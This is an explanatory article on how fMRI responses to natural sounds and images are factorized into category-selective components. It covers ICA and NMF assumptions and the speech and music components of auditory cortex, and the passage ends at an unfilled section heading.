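# Finding category-selective components in human cortex by factorizing fMRI responses

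## What a voxel measures and how its response can be split into components

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity in the living human brain by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Researchers have mostly used it to test specific questions about a patch of cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, such as whether it responds more to faces than to objects. Since about 2010, some neuroscientists have instead recorded responses throughout a stretch of cortex while a person views many natural images or listens to many natural sounds. An algorithm then splits the whole table of responses into a handful of components, using no information about what the stimuli were.

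Several of the components are category-selective, meaning they respond much more to one kind of stimulus than to others. Auditory cortex had components for speech and music, and visual cortex had components for faces, scenes, bodies, text and food. Some matched areas that neuroscientists had known for years, but earlier searches had largely missed selectivity for music and food. How much a component reveals about the brain depends on what the scanner measures and what the algorithm assumes.

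### What the scanner records

Neurons use oxygen and glucose from nearby blood vessels. When they become active, they draw more oxygen from the blood, but their activity also releases substances that widen the local vessels. According to the review *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*, the extra blood flow normally brings in more oxygen than the extra activity consumes, so blood near active neurons becomes richer in oxygen. The scanner can detect this change because haemoglobin has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen. According to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, the blood response comes a few seconds after the neural activity.

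The fMRI signal is also indirect. *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2008) described the blood-oxygen signal as a surrogate for the combined activity of large masses of neurons. Recordings in monkeys showed that it follows a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output, the electrical spikes that neurons send onward. In some cases the blood response persisted at full strength even though spiking had stopped. Attention also changes the signal strongly. So a voxel that responds to music need not contain neurons that fire more to music, although that is often the natural guess. The same uncertainty applies to a component extracted from many voxels.

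A voxel is the small block of tissue that forms the unit of an fMRI image. Many current studies use voxels about 2 millimetres on a side. Logothetis puts the average density of cortex at 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a 2-millimetre voxel filled with cortex holds roughly 160,000 to 240,000 neurons. *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* (Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott, 2015) also puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. Older studies used larger voxels, averaging 55 cubic millimetres among the 300 most cited papers that Logothetis examined. At the same density, a voxel of that volume holds over a million neurons. Many researchers then blurred the images to reduce noise.

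All those neurons contribute to a single number. If a tenth of the neurons in a voxel respond only to music and the rest respond equally to every sound, the voxel will respond about 11 percent more to music than to anything else. A voxel in which every neuron responds about 11 percent more to music would give the same reading.

### Finding areas by contrast

The traditional way to find a category-selective area is with a localizer, a short preparatory scan that contrasts two kinds of stimulus. For example, a person in the scanner sees blocks of faces alternating with blocks of objects. For each voxel, the researcher subtracts the estimated response to objects from the estimated response to faces, then maps the voxels where the difference is reliably above zero. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues,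 2025) describes a recent version in which people watch short videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and letter strings while doing an unrelated listening task. The researchers look within the anatomical zone where an area usually lies and keep the 10 percent of voxels with the most significant contrast. They measure the selectivity of those voxels in separate data so that the selection does not inflate the estimate. Fourteen minutes of scanning is enough to locate 14 regions in a new person.

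The contrast method has a good record. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) reviews three areas that Kanwisher's laboratory identified with it: the fusiform face area, the parahippocampal place area and the extrastriate body area. Each is in roughly the same place in virtually every healthy person and responds about twice as strongly to its own category as to any other. These effects are large for brain imaging, and dozens of follow-up experiments have tested them against rival explanations.

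But the map depends on both conditions in the subtraction. *Properties of face localizer activations and their application* reports a face area in both hemispheres for faces minus houses and for faces minus landscapes, but only in the right hemisphere for faces minus mixed objects. A more serious limitation is that researchers must think of the category first. Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, point out that such work cannot reveal selectivities nobody thought to look for, or show how prominent the known ones are in the overall organization of visual cortex.

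Kanwisher had already worried about this in 2010. Faces, places and bodies resemble two of the mental faculties that Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, proposed around 1800 with no real evidence, and she asked whether culture was also determining what modern researchers found. She and Paul Downing had searched more widely by screening 20 categories, among them tools, spiders and snakes, cars, musical instruments and food. The face, place and body areas appeared in each person, but no new area did.

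Food was on the list, and Khosla and colleagues later reported a food component. A test can miss selectivity for a category if the neurons that respond to it share voxels with other neurons. Logothetis pointed out that subtraction designs separate two functions only where the functions occupy different tissue, and that overlapping populations are likely to disappear in the average. Voxel size mattered in Kanwisher's own search for a region selective for written words. Her group failed for several years to find a spot that responded more to words than to line drawings. When better scanners allowed finer voxels, the group found one in most people, about a tenth the volume of the face area.

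Smaller voxels help when a population of neurons forms a small clump, but they help much less when two populations interleave, because even a small voxel then contains some of both. In that case, researchers can use fMRI adaptation, in which they repeat a stimulus until the response declines, then change one property and see whether the response recovers. This can reveal neurons sensitive to that property even inside a mixed voxel, but the experimenter must still choose which property to change, and the decline may have occurred in another region that sends input to the one under study. Encoding models, which predict each voxel's response from measured features of the stimulus, can handle thousands of stimuli at once, but the researcher must still supply the features.

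### Splitting a table of responses

Voxel decomposition takes on both problems together. An experimenter presents S stimuli and records from V voxels. The responses fill a table D, with one row for each stimulus and one column for each voxel. The model is

D ≈ RW

where R has S rows and N columns, and W has N rows and V columns. N is the number of components and is much smaller than S or V. Each column of R is a response profile, which lists how strongly one component responds to every stimulus. The matching row of W holds the voxel weights, which state how much that component contributes to every voxel. For one voxel, the equation amounts to a recipe: take so much of the first profile, so much of the second, and add them up.

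Adding the components' responses is reasonable because a voxel pools its neurons' activity and, as Norman-Haignere and colleagues note, the blood response is roughly linear in the underlying neural response. The factorization is also much smaller than the data. Their table had 165 sounds and 11,065 voxels pooled from ten people, or about 1.8 million numbers. With the six components they settled on, R and W together contain 67,380. If so few numbers reproduce most of the repeatable variation, the voxels must share a lot of structure.

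Unfortunately a good fit does not identify the components. Take any invertible N-by-N matrix A and use it to mix the profiles, so that R becomes RA. Then undo the mixing in the weights, so that W becomes A⁻¹W. The product is

(RA)(A⁻¹W) = R(AA⁻¹)W = RW

and every predicted response stays exactly as it was. Longer scans and cleaner data cannot help, because the two versions make identical predictions for every stimulus and voxel in the table. Some choices of A are harmless. They reorder the components, or double a profile while halving its weights, which is why component responses come in arbitrary units. Other choices turn a profile for music into a profile for music and speech. This is the rotation ambiguity, although rotations are only the most familiar of the matrices that cause it.

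Some further assumption has to pick one answer, and the standard methods differ mainly in which assumption they make.

Principal component analysis (PCA) first finds the pattern that accounts for the most variance, then the orthogonal pattern that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. No other linear method explains more variance with the same number of components. But there is little reason to expect the profiles of real neural populations to be orthogonal.

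Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on the fact that a sum of independent random quantities tends to look more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do. If a population contributes a lot to a few voxels and almost nothing to the rest, its weights are far from a bell curve, and mixing them with the weights of other populations brings them closer to one. The algorithm therefore searches for the components whose weights are least bell-shaped. If the true weights followed bell curves, the search could not distinguish them from mixtures, because the mixtures would follow bell curves too.

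Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in R or W. Non-negative weights make sense because a voxel cannot contain a negative amount of a population. For responses, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) argue in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* that negative values make little sense in the ventral visual pathway, the object-recognition route along the underside of the brain, because a stimulus usually raises activity there. The assumption about responses seems less safe than the one about weights, because Logothetis describes experiments in which the fMRI signal dropped below its resting level, and in some of them spiking also decreased.

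Clustering sorts voxels into groups and gives each group one profile, so each column of W in the equation has a single non-zero entry. Clustering is therefore good at finding common profiles but can't separate the responses of two populations in the same voxel. In *Data-driven functional clustering reveals dominance of face, place, and body selectivity*, Vul, Lashkari and colleagues (2012) applied clustering to the ventral visual pathway and found that selectivity for faces, places and bodies dominated.

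PCA is also insensitive to rotation, which matters for comparing brains with artificial networks. If a researcher replaces the voxels with rotated mixtures of voxels, PCA returns the same profiles, whereas NMF returns different ones, as Marvi and colleagues showed in simulations. PCA therefore cannot exploit any tendency of real neurons to align with particular response directions. A privileged axis is a direction that a system's units consistently align with, even though many other directions would carry the same information. Areas selective for faces or places are evidence that visual cortex has privileged axes.

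### Three voxels and three sounds

A toy example shows how much depends on the choice. It has three sounds (music, speech and noise) and two populations of neurons. Population M responds only to music, with the profile (1, 0, 0). Population P responds equally to music and speech, with the profile (1, 1, 0), as neurons tuned to pitch might. Voxel A contains only M, voxel B contains equal parts of both, and voxel C contains only P.

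The scanner measures only the combined response of each voxel, which is (1, 0, 0) for voxel A, (1, 0.5, 0) for voxel B and (1, 1, 0) for voxel C. Voxel B responds only twice as strongly to music as to speech, although half of its neurons do not respond to speech at all. If a scan contained only voxels like B and C, the contrast of music with speech would show only a mild preference for music.

Now suppose that a researcher has only the nine measured numbers and wants two components. At least three answers reproduce the data perfectly:

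| Two response profiles (music, speech, noise) | Weights in A | Weights in B | Weights in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the real populations | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |

PCA on the raw numbers, without subtracting averages, gives none of the three. Its profiles are about (0.87, 0.50, 0) and (0.50, −0.87, 0), which one might describe as "sound in general, music somewhat more" and "music as opposed to speech". Although these profiles summarize the table accurately, they don't match any population in the tissue.

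Non-negativity rules out the pair of profiles (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), because voxel A would need to contain minus one unit of P. It does not rule out the pair (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which gives a music component that is equally strong in every voxel and a speech component that grows stronger from A to C. This pair fits the data perfectly with no negative numbers, even though the brain in this example has no speech-selective neurons. Replacing the second profile with any profile of the form (t, 1, 0), where t is between 0 and 1, works equally well.

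A preference for sparsity, meaning as many zeros as possible, might decide between the two answers, but which one it favors depends on where the zeros are counted. The real populations, M and P, have two zeros among their six weights, and the speech-and-music answer has one, so a researcher who assumes that each voxel contains few populations will recover M and P. Among the six numbers in the profiles, the real populations have three zeros and the speech-and-music answer has four, so a researcher who assumes that each population responds to few stimuli will report a speech component instead. Counting zeros in both matrices together doesn't decide between them, because each answer has five.

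Non-negativity recovers population M in every case because voxel A contains only that population. Without voxel A, the profile (2, 1, 0) becomes acceptable, with positive weights throughout, and the all-or-none music population may never appear. Decomposition is most useful for populations that always share their voxels, but the results for those populations also depend most on the assumption.

Better stimuli can instead rule out some of the false answers. Add a fourth sound, solo drumming, which excites M because it is music but does not excite P because it has no clear pitch. The profiles are now (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0). The false speech component, P minus M, now has a response of −1 to drumming, so non-negativity excludes it and all the intermediate versions. Only the two real populations remain. A large and varied set of stimuli is therefore useful even if it reveals no unexpected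 category, because each sound or picture that drives one population without another removes some of the false answers.

### What "hypothesis-free" means

Several of these studies call their method hypothesis-free, which is accurate in two respects. The algorithm receives no labels identifying row 12 as a violin and row 13 as a dog. It also receives no voxel positions, so it cannot favour components whose voxels lie side by side. Shuffling the rows and columns of D would produce the same components, with their entries shuffled to match. When a component's weights form a compact patch of cortex in a similar place in different people, that is real evidence, because the procedure does not impose this pattern.

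Kanwisher described an early test of this approach in 2010. Her group showed people eight categories of image and searched for the response profiles that best described large numbers of voxels. The search did not favor profiles that pick out one category, so it could equally have found a profile that was high for half the categories and low for the rest. Profiles selective for faces, places and bodies were among the five most robust. The researchers then divided each category in two, to make 16 conditions, and did not give the algorithm the pairing. It again found a profile that was high for both sets of faces and low for everything else, and likewise for scenes and bodies. Kanwisher concluded that these selectivities belong to the brain's response and are not a cultural projection. She also took the results to suggest that the brain lacks similar specializations for many other categories,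 but the evidence for this was weaker because the test could not detect selectivity for categories it did not include. She said that a test with stimuli more representative of ordinary visual experience was under way.

The scientist still chooses the stimuli, and this is probably the most consequential choice. For their sound experiment, Norman-Haignere and colleagues picked recognizable recordings that people rated as common in daily life, and they describe their components as the dominant sources of variation across such sounds. The analysis will miss a component whose response hardly varies across the stimuli, no matter how many neurons it has.

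The scientist also chooses the region and which of its voxels respond reliably enough to keep. Pooling several people's data into one table, as the sound study did, assumes that they all share the same profiles. The scientist can instead decompose each person's data separately and then look for components that match. Agreement between people is then a finding rather than an assumption, but each decomposition is based on less data.

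The analyst must also choose the number of components. Adding components never makes the fit to the same data worse, so fit alone can't determine how many to use. The sound study stopped adding components when more no longer improved the prediction of data held back from the analysis. Marvi and colleagues used 20 for visual cortex, based on a statistical criterion in earlier work by Khosla and colleagues that weighs fit against complexity. They report similar results with 10 to 30 components. This stability is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that visual cortex has exactly 20 components. Norman-Haignere and colleagues say that their six components reflect the scanner's resolution, the noise and the range of sounds, and that auditory cortex may well have more dimensions.

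Finally, a decomposition outputs only a column of numbers for each component, so a person has to label it "music" or "food" by looking at which stimuli score highest. In the toy example, the profile (1, 1, 0) could mean pitch, sounds that people make, or sounds worth listening to. Three sounds are too few to distinguish these interpretations, and adding drumming would help only a little. The labels are hypotheses formed after looking at the data, and they need to be tested in new experiments with stimuli chosen to try to disprove them.

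## Speech and music components in auditory cortex

In the sound experiment by Norman-Haignere and colleagues, the algorithm returned six columns of numbers. The researchers labelled two of them "speech" and "music", then ran a second experiment to check those labels.

### The sounds and the listeners

The researchers started with 280 everyday sounds for which they could find a recognizable two-second recording. People online tried to pick out each sound from ten options, and the researchers dropped every sound with an accuracy below 80 percent. Other online raters judged how often they heard the remaining 238 in daily life. The researchers kept the 160 most common, of which the top three were a man speaking, a flushing toilet and pouring liquid. They then added five clips of foreign speech, in German, French, Italian, Russian and Hindi, to separate the sound of speech from its meaning.

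Ten people aged 19 to 27 listened to the sounds in the scanner. All were native English speakers with no formal music training in the previous five years. Because the scanner is noisy, it took images in one-second bursts, and the sounds played in the 2.4-second gaps between them. Each sound played five times in a row, and listeners pressed a button when they heard the one repetition that was slightly quieter. This task encouraged them to attend equally to all the sounds. A session lasted about an hour and a half, long enough for only one such block per sound. Everyone completed two sessions, and eight people returned for a third, which the researchers reserved for checking results from the first two.

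The researchers analysed a large region around the upper part of the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. They kept a voxel if it responded more to sound than to silence and if its responses to the 165 sounds repeated from the first session to the second. Their measure of repeatability kept voxels that respond about equally to all sounds, which an ordinary correlation between sessions would have excluded. Primary auditory cortex, the first cortical stage of hearing, has many of these voxels. About 64 percent of the sound-responsive voxels passed, or 11,065 voxels.

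### How the algorithm chose its components

The main algorithm is a form of independent component analysis with two steps. The first compresses the table of responses with principal component analysis:

D ≈ USV

Here U holds N orthogonal response profiles, S holds their sizes, and V holds the weight of each profile in every voxel. The researchers used N = 6.

The second step deals with the rotation ambiguity. A 6-by-6 mixing matrix has 36 free numbers. The algorithm requires the weights of different components to have equal variance and to be uncorrelated across voxels, which fixes 21 of them. The other 15 are the angles of a rotation, one for each pair of components. The algorithm looks for the rotation T that makes the distribution of values in each row of W = TV as non-Gaussian as possible. The response profiles are then R = UST⁻¹.

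The factorization avoids weights that follow a bell curve because mixing populations pushes the weights toward one. Suppose that population A contributes one unit to a tenth of the voxels and nothing to the others, and that population B does the same in its own, independently chosen tenth. A histogram of either set of weights has a tall spike at zero and a small spike at one. In an equal mixture of the two, 81 percent of voxels have neither population, 18 percent have one and 1 percent have both, so the histogram has three steps and falls away more gradually. With more populations in the mixture, it would approach a bell curve.

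Excess kurtosis gives a rough measure of the change. It is zero for a bell curve and positive for a distribution with heavy tails. For either population alone it is about 5.1. If the two sets of weights have equal variance and the mixture uses a rotation by angle θ, the figure becomes

5.1 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

which is 4.1 at 20 degrees and 2.6 at 45 degrees. It returns to 5.1 only at multiples of 90 degrees, where each component again contains a single population. An algorithm that turns the angle until the weights look least Gaussian will therefore recover A and B.

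Kurtosis does not register every departure from a bell curve, however. A distribution can be lopsided and still have an excess kurtosis of zero. Norman-Haignere and colleagues used negentropy instead:

J(y) = H(y_gauss) − H(y)

H(y) is the entropy of the component's weights, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and H(y_gauss) is the entropy of a bell curve with the same variance. The bell curve has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, so negentropy is zero for a bell curve and positive for any other distribution. *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis* (2014) shows that the rotation with the highest total negentropy also makes the data most probable if the components are statistically independent.

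Negentropy is hard to estimate from a small sample, so FastICA, a widely used ICA program, maximizes a substitute instead. *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm* (2018) traces this substitute to a series of approximations. Norman-Haignere and colleagues had over 11,000 weights per component, enough to calculate entropy directly from a histogram. Their algorithm works well with around 10,000 data points, according to the documentation for *npica*, a Python version on PyPI.

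The search algorithm rotates two components through a grid of angles and keeps the angle that gives the highest total. It does this for all 15 pairs, then repeats the process until no rotation of any pair raises the total.

### A second algorithm

The requirement that weights be uncorrelated is questionable because two real populations may tend to occupy the same voxels. Their true weights would then be correlated, and the algorithm could not recover them exactly. The researchers therefore repeated all their analyses with a second algorithm that does not impose this requirement.

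The researchers adapted their model from a method for breaking up audio recordings, described in *A Generative Product-of-Filters Model of Audio* (Liang, Hoffman and Mysore, 2013). The model treats each weight as a draw from a Gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. Depending on its shape parameter, a Gamma distribution can pile up near zero with a long tail or look much like a bell curve. Each component had its own shape parameter, so one population could occupy a few voxels while another spread widely. The algorithm then searched for the response profiles that made the measured data most probable, averaging over all possible weights. The prior treated the weights as independent, but the weights inferred from the data could be correlated.

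Both algorithms gave very similar profiles and weights, so the components are unlikely to be a by-product of the negentropy measure or of the requirement that weights be uncorrelated. This agreement is a weaker test of the assumption that the weights are non-Gaussian, because both algorithms rely on it.

The researchers tested that assumption by measuring the weights again in independent data. If the true weights had followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), any departure from it would have been due to chance and would not have recurred in the new data. For all six components, the weights were skewed, with a longer tail on one side, and sparse, with more values near zero and more extreme values than a bell curve has. In every case, a curve with adjustable skew and tails predicted left-out weights significantly better than a bell curve did.

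The negentropy algorithm could also have found weight distributions less sparse than a bell curve, so the sparsity reflects the data. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that it comes from anatomy. If neurons with similar preferences sit close together, they will contribute a lot to a small fraction of voxels and little to the rest. The weight maps did show this kind of clustering. However, ICA also requires the populations to be approximately independent of one another, which skewed and sparse weights do not prove.

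### Why there are six

Six components explained more than 80 percent of the explainable variance (the variation in responses that repeats across scans) in the median voxel of each person, averaged over the ten people. Predictions of held-back data were also best with six components. *Revealing functional organization by modeling fMRI responses to natural stimuli* (Norman-Haignere, 2018) showed that predictions got worse with more than six. Additional components mostly reproduce noise, which differs from one set of scans to the next.

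The components did not depend much on the exact list of sounds. The researchers repeated the analysis with random subsets of 100 sounds, and the profiles typically correlated above 0.95 with the originals. A later reanalysis, *Component encoding* (Skrill and Norman-Haignere, 2024), split the data into two parts that had no sounds or listeners in common and recovered the speech and music components with the help of a neural network's description of the sounds.

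The experiment may have missed some dimensions of auditory cortex. Other researchers have linked parts of auditory cortex to spatial hearing, but this experiment did not vary the location of sounds, so no component could reflect it. Each sound was also repeated so few times that a weak but real seventh component might have looked like noise.

### Four components for acoustic features

The researchers numbered the components by how well standard acoustic measures accounted for them, from best to worst. The table gives each component's preferred sounds, the location of its largest weights, and the correlation between its profiles in independent scans. The last column gives the percentage of each component's explainable variance that the acoustic measures account for. The weight maps of all six components were significantly similar across people.

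| Component | Responds most to | Largest weights | Repeatability (r) | Acoustic measures explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low frequencies | Low-frequency part of primary auditory cortex | 0.94 | 86% |
| 2 | High frequencies | High-frequency parts of primary auditory cortex | 0.88 | 76% |
| 3 | Rapid changes over time | Behind primary auditory cortex, near its border | 0.70 | 68% |
| 4 | Sounds with pitch | In front of primary auditory cortex, near its border | 0.93 | 67% |
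| 5 | Speech | Superior temporal gyrus, to the side of primary auditory cortex | 0.98 | Much less than category labels |
| 6 | Music | In front of primary auditory cortex, and behind it on the left | 0.92 | Much less than category labels |

Components 1 and 2 provide a check on the method, because neuroscientists already knew that primary auditory cortex has a map of sound frequency. The researchers measured this map separately by playing pure tones to their listeners. The weights of Component 1 fell mainly in the low-frequency field and those of Component 2 in the high-frequency fields. In Norman-Haignere's examples, the sounds that drove Component 1 most included a cello, a piano and a saxophone, while Component 2 responded strongly to velcro, scratching and tooth-brushing.

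Components 3 and 4 depend on how a sound's energy varies across time and frequency. Component 3 responded most to brief sounds that contain many frequencies, such as chopping food and walking on a hard surface. These appear as vertical streaks when frequency is plotted against time. Component 4 responded most to sustained sounds with evenly spaced frequencies, such as violin and trumpet, which appear as stacks of horizontal stripes. Component 4 also resembled regions in front of primary auditory cortex that earlier studies had found by testing directly for a response to pitch, so the decomposition recovered a second known result.

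To quantify these preferences, the researchers measured each sound's energy in six frequency bands and how strongly that energy varied at different speeds over time and at different spacings across frequency. They averaged these measures over each two-second clip. Knowing whether a sound was speech, music, an animal or a machine improved predictions of the responses of Components 1 to 4 little or not at all beyond what these measures achieved.

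Some neuroscientists had argued that the right hemisphere specializes in fine differences of frequency and the left in fine timing. The researchers found all six components in both hemispheres, and no component's average weight differed significantly between the two. When they pooled Components 1 and 4 and compared them with Components 2 and 3, they found a bias in the predicted direction, but it was very small relative to the variation within each hemisphere.

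### The speech and music components

The researchers asked online participants to assign each sound to one of 11 categories, and at least 30 people judged every sound. These category labels explained more than 80 percent of the explainable variance in both component 5 and component 6. Adding the acoustic measures improved the predictions very little.

Every sound that produced a high response in Component 5 was English or foreign speech. The next-highest category was music with vocals, which contains words. Laughter, crying and animal calls produced somewhat more response than sounds without a voice, but much less than speech. Component 5 lies close to regions that earlier studies had called voice-selective, but a component for voices in general should have responded more strongly to laughter.

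The speech component responded at least as strongly to foreign speech as to English, even after the researchers excluded languages that a listener had studied for a year or more. The component therefore does not seem to depend on understanding what someone says. Norman-Haignere and colleagues suggest that it may be an intermediate stage that handles units such as phonemes and syllables before the brain works out meaning. Their data don't show which features of speech drive the component or rule out that the same neurons also carry information about who is speaking.

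Listeners had classed 28 of the 30 sounds with the highest response in Component 6 as music. The other two, wind chimes and a ringtone, are both melodic, but listeners had classed them as environmental and mechanical sounds. Because the algorithm never saw the category labels, these exceptions suggest that the component responds to something about the sounds that the label "music" captures only approximately. Pitch alone does not explain the response, since speech has pitch and the component responded weakly to it.

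The acoustic comparison used measures averaged over each clip, which leave out the order of events within it. This is an important limitation because speech and music both have recognizable structure over fairly long stretches of time, and a component might respond to that structure or to some short-lived acoustic feature that was not measured.

### Scrambled speech and music

In the second experiment, eight of the ten listeners returned to hear intact and scrambled versions of speech and music. The speech consisted of two-second excerpts from eight German speakers, so that meaning would again not affect their responses. One listener had studied German and heard Russian instead. The music came from eight big-band recordings.

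The researchers scrambled the clips with a procedure called quilting, which cuts the sound into 30-millisecond pieces and reorders them. The program chooses an order in which the change from each piece to the next resembles the changes in the original recording, and it smooths the joins. Quilting preserves structure shorter than about 30 milliseconds and the typical changes between neighbouring pieces, but it disrupts longer structure such as syllables and melodies.

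The researchers did not run the decomposition again. They kept the voxel weights W from the first experiment and calculated the component responses to the new sounds from the same people's voxels:

R₂ = D₂Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

D₂ is the new table of voxel responses. The formula uses ordinary least squares to find the component responses that best reproduce the new data, given each component's weight in each voxel. Because the weights were fixed in advance, the researchers could not adjust the components to suit the test.

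Component 5 responded significantly more to intact than to scrambled speech, and Component 6 responded significantly more to intact than to scrambled music. Responses of Components 1 to 4 changed little, as expected if they track features that scrambling preserves. The effect of scrambling therefore depended on both the component and the category. If the brain just responded more to natural-sounding recordings, scrambling should have affected the components similarly for speech and music.

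This is fairly strong evidence that Components 5 and 6 depend on structure longer than 30 milliseconds. However, all the music was big band, and the participants' data had already been used to derive the components. The evidence also doesn't show which aspect of musical structure matters, because quilting disrupts melody, harmony and rhythm together. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* later used synthetic sounds to apply a stricter acoustic test to the same six components.

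### Why music selectivity was hard to see

Speech-selective regions were well known by 2015, but strong selectivity for music had little precedent. According to the McDermott Lab, earlier work, including the lab's own unpublished studies, had not shown it clearly. One reason is that most experiments used only a few kinds of sound, which made it hard to distinguish a response to music from a response to pitch. Norman-Haignere and colleagues proposed as a second reason that music-selective neurons share voxels with other neurons.

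To compare the music component with a conventional voxel analysis, the researchers used each listener's first scan to find the 10 percent of voxels with the most significant preference for music over other sounds, after controlling for the acoustic measures. They then measured those voxels' responses in the later scans. The component responded strongly to music and weakly to almost everything else, whereas the voxels' response declined gradually from the most to the least effective sounds, with no clear break between music and the rest. Acoustic measures predicted the voxels' response about as well as category labels did. Scrambling the music reduced the voxels' response only slightly, and the reduction was significantly larger in the component. From the voxel results alone, a researcher could reasonably have concluded that the area prefers certain acoustic features that are common in music.

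To measure the overlap, the researchers put the six components' response profiles on the same scale and calculated how much each one contributed to a voxel. They divided each contribution by the total of all six, ignoring minus signs, to get a normalized weight. A weight of 1 would mean that the voxel reflects a single component. For each component, they used two scans to choose the 10 percent of voxels with the most significant weights and a third scan to measure the weights in those voxels.

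The top speech voxels had a normalized weight of 0.70 on the speech component. The top music voxels had a weight of only 0.49 on the music component, with another 0.20 on Component 4, the pitch component, and the remaining 0.31 spread over the other four. The overlap with Component 4 makes music selectivity especially hard to see in these voxels. Most music has pitch, so it drives both components, while speech and ringing telephones also have pitch but drive only Component 4. The voxel's overall response therefore looks like a general response to pitch.

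Component 3, not music, was the most diluted of the six. Its top voxels had a normalized weight of 0.30, compared with 0.57 for Component 1, 0.47 for Component 2 and 0.55 for Component 4. Speech was the least diluted, probably because its neurons are more segregated from the others, which would explain why researchers found speech-selective areas so much earlier than music-selective ones. Mixing matters less for the acoustic components, because they all respond substantially to every category of sound and nobody expects their voxels to respond to only a few. Khosla and colleagues later described a similar dilution of the food component in visual cortex.

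Other evidence supports a separate population for music. Some patients lose the ability to perceive music after damage to a limited part of the brain, and several earlier imaging studies linked music to the area in front of primary auditory cortex, where Component 6 has some of its largest weights.

Still, no group of voxels carried the music component almost alone. The algorithm extrapolated the component's all-or-none profile from mixed voxels by accounting for pitch and the other components. In the example with voxels A, B and C, recovery of the pure music population was no longer guaranteed once voxel A was missing. Similarly, the music component's apparent purity depends on the assumption about weights. The scrambling experiment has the same dependence because it used the same weights to separate the components. This is less of a problem for the speech component, since individual voxels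 in the superior temporal gyrus already show a robust preference for speech.

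## How the speech and music components were tested

In the 2015 sound experiment, category labels predicted the speech and music components much better than acoustic measures did. That comparison is hard to interpret because acoustic features and categories are correlated in natural sounds. Speech gets louder and softer at roughly the rate of its syllables, and music varies at the rate of its beat. Neurons tuned to one of those rates could look selective for speech or music even if they were responding only to the rate.

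### Synthetic sounds with matched acoustics

In *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018) made synthetic sounds with the same acoustic statistics as natural ones, as measured by a standard two-stage model of hearing. The first stage simulates the cochlea by splitting a sound into frequency bands and tracking how the energy in each band changes over time. The second stage passes the result through a bank of filters, each tuned to one speed of change over time and one spacing across frequency. To make a synthetic version of a clip, the program started with noise and adjusted it repeatedly until every filter's output had the same histogram as for the natural clip. Each filter's output then has the same values equally often in both clips, but in a different order. This process removes the phonemes from speech and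 the melody from music.

The test works because fMRI is slow and adds up activity over a whole clip. Suppose that m_k(t) is the output of filter k during a clip of length T, and that neurons convert this output into firing by some fixed rule g. Their average firing is

a_k = (1/T) ∫ g(m_k(t)) dt

and the response of voxel i is a weighted sum of such averages:

v_i = Σ z_ik a_k

Rearranging a filter's output in time leaves its average unchanged, whatever the rule g. If the averages don't change, the voxel's response cannot change either, whatever the weights z. A voxel whose neurons behave like these filters must therefore respond equally to the natural and synthetic sounds. Unlike the scrambled clips of 2015, the synthetic sounds also preserve the overall amount of slower variation.

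Fifteen people listened to 36 natural sounds and their synthetic versions. Each natural sound lasted ten seconds and was played in two-second pieces. Many of the participants had taken part in the 2015 experiment, so the researchers did not need a new decomposition. For each original component, they found the weighted combination of voxels that best reproduced its responses to the 2015 sounds, then applied that combination to the new data. Components 5 and 6 again responded selectively to natural speech and natural music.

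To compare the two versions of each sound, the researchers used a normalized squared error:

NSE = mean[(x − y)²] / (mean[x²] + mean[y²] − 2 · mean[x] · mean[y])

Here x is the response to a natural sound and y is the response to its synthetic partner. The denominator is the error expected if the sounds were paired at random, so 0 means identical responses and 1 means no correspondence. After correction for scanner noise, the error was 0.45 for the speech component and 0.55 for the music component. For Components 1 to 4, which respond more strongly to particular acoustic features, it was 0.06, 0.12, 0.26 and 0.19. The speech and music components each had significantly higher errors than Components 1 to 4, except that the difference between speech and Component 3 was not significant (p = 0.076). Component 3 had the least repeatable responses.

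The errors for speech and music came mainly from weaker responses to the synthetic sounds, while the correlation between natural and synthetic responses stayed high. Weaker responses can produce a large error without lowering the correlation. For example, if a component responded at 1 to the quarter of sounds that are music, 0.3 to their synthetic versions and 0 to everything else, the correlation would be perfect but the error would be 0.52. The music component also responded more to synthetic music than to other synthetic sounds, and the speech component showed the same pattern with synthetic speech. Some of the selectivity may therefore come from tuning to acoustic features that are common in speech or music, but a large part of it does not.

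Maps of individual voxels, which do not depend on any decomposition, showed the same pattern. Natural and synthetic sounds produced nearly equal responses in primary auditory cortex and increasingly different ones further away. The difference was larger outside primary auditory cortex in both hemispheres of all eight people the researchers scanned most. In one example voxel outside this region, the error between responses to natural and synthetic sounds was 0.73, compared with 0.08 between two measurements of the same sounds.

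Norman-Haignere and McDermott also fitted the filter model to the responses to natural sounds, as a standard encoding model. It predicted the responses of voxels outside primary auditory cortex fairly well, even for voxels that responded very differently to the natural and synthetic sounds. Testing the model only on natural sounds would therefore have missed a clear failure. The experiment rules out a wide range of models built from such filters, but a model that combined the filters' outputs in further stages might still account for the speech and music components. These components could respond to complicated acoustic patterns that happen to be typical of speech or music.

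### Musical training and early life

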